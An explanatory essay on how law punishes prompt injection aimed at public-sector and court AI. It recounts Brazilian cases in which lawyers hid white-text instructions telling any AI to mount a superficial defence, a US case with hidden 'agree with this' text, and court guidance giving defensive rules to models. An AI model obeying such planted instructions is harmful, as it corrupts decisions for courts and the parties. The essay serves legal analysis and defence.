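Article 2 of the UN Convention against Corruption defines a public official as "any person" who holds a legislative, executive, administrative or judicial office, paid or unpaid. The definition also includes anyone else who performs a public function or provides a public service. It covers an unpaid village councillor but not software, even if a government gives the software an official title.

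Britain's Bribery Act 2010 has the same limit. The main offence is to offer, promise or give an advantage to "another person" so that someone performs a function improperly, and the Act defines a foreign public official as an "individual". A British road builder that planted a sentence in an Albanian tender would therefore not have bribed Diella. If the firm paid an engineer to change Diella's instructions, it could be prosecuted for bribery, and the people involved could face up to ten years in prison. The Act also covers bribes to private employees, so this would apply whether the engineer worked for the agency or its supplier.

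Lawmakers have little reason to redefine software as an official, because bribery law still works against corrupt people who control it, and manipulating its input needs a different offence.

### Fraud, computer misuse and bid-rigging

The offence of fraud covers content substitution well. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a false statement counts even if someone submits it to a machine, "with or without human intervention". In Germany, ordinary fraud requires a person to be mistaken, so parliament created a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986, which includes using incorrect data to influence a computer's result. A planted instruction is harder to prosecute as a false statement, because an instruction such as "award full marks" is neither true nor false. A prosecutor could still argue that the bidder had falsely presented the document as an ordinary bid.

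Computer misuse laws generally require an unauthorised act, and the contractor could argue that the town authorised the upload by inviting it to bid. In *DPP v Lennon*, an English case from 2006, a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer, and the defence argued that a mail server exists to receive email. The court held that the employer's implied consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, an invitation to bid might not cover commands to the software that reads the bids, but it is uncertain whether a court would extend the case that far.

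Bid-rigging usually means an agreement between competitors, so a bidder who acts alone does not commit it. Brazil's penal code has a broader offence of defeating the competitive character of a tender by fraud. This offence might cover a lone bidder, and it carries four to eight years in prison.

### Misconduct in court

Courts have another option, because people who file documents owe them a duty of good faith. CIJMG, a research centre of the Minas Gerais courts, set out the possible penalties in *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note dated 5 May. It considers a hidden prompt bad-faith litigation, and possibly also an offence against the dignity of justice, which resembles contempt of court. In the most serious cases, using a hidden prompt could be the crime of procedural fraud.

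The criminal charge is the most doubtful of these. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a guide for lawyers from the Mato Grosso bar, calls it controversial and gives the penalty as detention for three months to two years, plus a fine. The offence also requires intent to mislead the judge or a court expert, so it would not cover text aimed only at the other side's lawyers.

Lawyers elsewhere would face similar rules. Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026), of the law firm Greenberg Traurig, point to English solicitors' duties to act with integrity and not to mislead the court. They add that a party in an arbitration could resist enforcement of the award if hidden text had distorted an AI's review of the evidence.

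### The white text in Parauapebas

The first known penalty came on 12 May 2026 in Parauapebas, Brazil. A worker had claimed about R$842,500 for three years of undeclared employment. The statement of claim, signed by two lawyers, contained an instruction in white text on a white background for any AI to contest the petition superficially and not challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

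Galileu, the labour courts' drafting tool, flagged the line and did not process it, according to a court statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). The judge then examined the text before deciding what to do. Sagin credits the court with the discovery and does not mention an alert, but both accounts can be true if the court changed the font colour to confirm what Galileu had found.

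The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,250, and reported them to the bar and the regional labour court. The maximum fine was 20%. The employer had never responded to the claim, so the hidden text had no effect on the case, but the judge held that the misconduct was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the text. Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon* recounts that the client won part of the claim and paid nothing, because a client does not draft the petition.

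The lawyers could challenge the fine on at least two grounds. Brazil's code of civil procedure normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, but the judge set this protection aside, reasoning that sabotage is not part of representing a client. CIJMG also believes that a judge must warn people before imposing this kind of fine. eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers Put Prompt Injection in a Document* (2026) reported in June that the decision was open to appeal. There is no sign yet of whether the lawyers appealed or what the result was.

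### Court or opposing counsel

The judge concluded that the lawyers wanted to influence any AI that the court or the opposing party might use, according to a translation Zeller quotes in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*. Lerer sees the court's system as the target. The lawyers denied trying to influence the court and said the line was a legitimate attempt to protect their client from AI.

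The wording suggests that they were aiming mainly at the employer's lawyer, since defendants, not judges, contest petitions and challenge documents. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, also describes the line as an attempt to get AI to write a superficial defence. If this is right, the best-known case of its kind was probably not an attempt to corrupt an AI official, although the line could also have weakened a draft judgment.

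### Other penalties in Brazil

Similar cases followed within months:

| Place and date (2026) | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sousa, Paraíba, June | Fines of R$32,800 | An appeal judge refused to suspend them |
| Rondônia, June | Provisional suspension by the bar | Disciplinary proceedings |
| Minas Gerais, reported in June | Court sanctions, details unclear | Ethical and criminal investigations |
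| Salvador, Bahia, July | Fines, amount unclear | Further investigation |
| Supreme Court, reported in October | Fine of R$5,000 | Unclear |

PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reports the Paraíba fines, and its *Caso inédito* (2026) reports the appeal judge's refusal. In Rondônia, the bar acted before it had formally received the court's report, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

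The evidence for Minas Gerais and Bahia is weaker because it comes from machine-written summaries in an incident monitor, OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* (2026) and OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System*. In the Bahia case, a lawyer in Salvador hid a prompt in a document for the regional labour court, and Galileu detected it.

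*Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court fine went to a lawyer defending someone accused over the attacks on Brazil's government buildings on 8 January 2023. In November, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reported a fine at the same court for an instruction written in small letters. This may be the same case.

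### Advice to Brazilian judges

The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of Brazil's courts, issued its own advice in June. *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) recommends that courts treat every filing as untrusted, keep hidden text away from the model, and save that text with its page and origin so that they can later establish who was responsible. The CNJ warns that a summary distorted by a planted instruction can still look impartial, and that human review can become a formality in a busy court.

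CIJMG's defensive prompt for judges goes too far. It tells the AI to report any hidden command, which is sensible, but also to draft a ruling that imposes the maximum fine and refers the matter to the bar and prosecutors. The model would prepare a punishment before anyone had asked who planted the text. Someone who slipped a hidden instruction into an opponent's evidence might get the opponent fined. The same note advises judges to question the party before imposing a contempt-type fine, and Galileu leaves room for that questioning because it reports only the technical facts.

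CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026) explains that Acre's state courts adopted the note in July, along with a protocol from a federal appeals court. The protocol has 11 rules that a user pastes in at the start of each session. If the model finds serious signs of manipulation, it should withhold its draft until the user confirms. These rules may help, but they are also text in a prompt, so a planted instruction can compete with them.

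### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

An American court dealt with hidden text in August 2026. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a medical company in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that his filings included text in tiny white letters telling any AI model to agree with them. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines* reports that the filing of 24 July was a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default".

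Someone at the court noticed unusual blank space on the page. The prompt injection could not have worked on the court, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings. Elliott called it an audit of the court's systems. But EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) recounts that Elliott hid more text after the judge, Walter Spader, had specifically warned against it. In one message, Elliott expressed the hope that nobody could see it, and the same filing had a hidden link to a video.

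Spader compared the hidden instructions to having an automated agent secretly contact a juror. Elliott may continue the lawsuit but must file everything on paper. This penalty costs less than a large fine and makes another attempt much harder, since white text doesn't show on a printed page. Elliott objected that the court's scan of the paper might still pick up pale grey text. A town could similarly require paper bids from a bidder who had hidden text before.

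### When cheating pays

The Parauapebas fine allows a rough test of deterrence. Let d be the chance of detection, s the chance that an undetected attempt works, G the gain from success and F the fine. For someone who only calculates, cheating pays when

(1 − d) × s × G > d × F

so the detection rate needed to make cheating unprofitable is anything above

sG / (sG + F)

Suppose the hidden text works 10% of the time and would win half of the R$842,500 claim. The expected gain before allowing for detection is then R$42,125. With a fine of R$84,250, courts have to catch more than a third of attempts for the attempts to lose money on average. That threshold is the same for a claim of any size because the gain and the fine are both shares of the claim.

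The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Case | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% success, fine of 10% of the claim | 33% |
| The same, with the maximum fine of 20% | 20% |
| The same as the first case, but 50% success | 71% |
| The same as the first case, plus a suspension that costs R$200,000 in income | 13% |
| The same as the first case, but the lawyer gets only 30% of the gain | 13% |

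Professional discipline therefore matters more than the fine for many lawyers, and a provisional suspension like the one in Rondônia also takes effect quickly. A small fixed fine deters much less. If a defendant would pay R$1 million for a better outcome and hidden text had only a 1% chance of securing it, a R$5,000 fine would deter the attempt only if the detection rate were above 67%. A penalty from the bar would lower that threshold.

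Exclusion from future tenders could play the same role for companies. If the road contract is worth €500,000 in profit and a false safety claim has a 30% chance of working, a €50,000 fine deters the contractor only if the town detects more than 75% of such claims. EU law also lets public buyers exclude a firm for up to three years for trying to unduly influence a decision. If exclusion cost the contractor another €1 million in profit, the threshold would fall to 12.5%.

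Heavier fines for hidden prompts will do little to deter bidders from submitting false information. A bidder can pass off a false accident figure as a clerical error, so the penalty may be lower than for a hidden prompt. The probability of detection, d, is probably lower too, unless the town checks the figure against its own register.

### Who answers to the losing bidder

Punishing whoever cheated does not compensate the victim. Suppose a local firm loses a road contract because the town's AI model accepted a competitor's false safety claim and an officer signed the award. The firm could blame four parties, and each might blame another.

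*The minister* can answer to voters. Rama formally took responsibility for Diella, but voting him out would not return a contract to the firm that lost it. Legally, *the agency* made the award, so it can reopen the tender or pay damages. *The supplier* has a contract with the agency and usually owes the losing bidder nothing under it. *The signing officer* can face discipline for carelessness, but may not have had time to check the claim.

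The agency should answer for the decision first, because a losing bidder can identify it and does not have to prove which component failed. The agency can then recover its costs from whoever cheated or from the supplier, and discipline an officer who ignored a clear warning. This works only if the losing bidder can get the records and the agency cannot defend the award by blaming the software.

Judges in Brazil remain responsible for rulings they prepare with AI. Sagin adds that a party who could prove manipulation might argue that the ruling was void. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino go further in *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, treating a failure to detect hidden prompts as a breach of the courts' own AI rules. Their reading would give courts a reason to invest in detection, though it seems harsh if the attack was new and the court had tested its system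 properly.

### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates duties that could help a victim find out what happened. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and both the supplier and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and be able to override or stop it.

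These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed their start date for systems in listed areas, such as public benefits and the courts, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Suppliers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The list includes AI that helps decide who is eligible for public aid, or that helps judges research facts and apply the law. It does not include AI that scores bids for public contracts, so the road tender would probably fall outside these duties. Six months of logs is also too little for a corruption inquiry. Prosecutors in the AKSHI case are examining the affairs of a company founded in 2023, more than two years before the first arrests. Governments should keep a tender's logs for at least as long as prosecutors can bring charges over it.

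### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how hard it can be to establish who is responsible for an automated decision. From 2015, the government compared people's annual income in tax records with the fortnightly income they had declared while receiving benefits. If the figures did not match and the person provided no better evidence, the system averaged the annual income across the fortnights and issued a demand for repayment.

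Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second could appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system could then calculate a debt even if the person had declared everything correctly. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

No one was clearly responsible, because each part of the government could rely on another. Officials sent out debts they had not calculated, the department in charge of the system relied on another department's view of the law, and ministers relied on assurances that the scheme was lawful. The scheme went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful.

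The Australian government answered for the scheme before individuals did. In November 2019, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It later agreed to repay about A$750 million that it had collected from some 381,000 people, and settled a class action. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023, called it "neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, referred people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024, the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

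Robodebt's victims got their money back years before investigators had worked out which officials were to blame. Although the scheme used simple arithmetic rather than a language model, and nobody manipulated it for a contract, that delay is a good reason to make the agency answer first in cases involving AI officials too. A named person should also have to approve the legal basis for automated decisions before the system starts making them, so that investigators do not have to reconstruct who approved it.

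### Measuring whether penalties work

Brazil's courts keep an archive of electronic filings that researchers could use to test whether fines deter hidden prompts. According to Sagin, the national database held about 3.6 billion documents by 2023. Researchers could scan a random sample of the original files for hidden commands and compare the rate before and after the Parauapebas ruling. They could also check how many of the attempts courts had noticed at the time, which would give the first real estimate of d.

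A fall in the rate would support the optimists, particularly if it was steepest where bars had suspended lawyers. A rise would suggest that more people had learned the trick from the publicity than had been deterred by the fines. The researchers should also check a sample of factual claims against official records, because some lawyers may have switched from hidden commands to false claims. To test accountability, they could follow the people harmed by manipulated decisions and record how many got a new decision or compensation, from whom, and how long it took.
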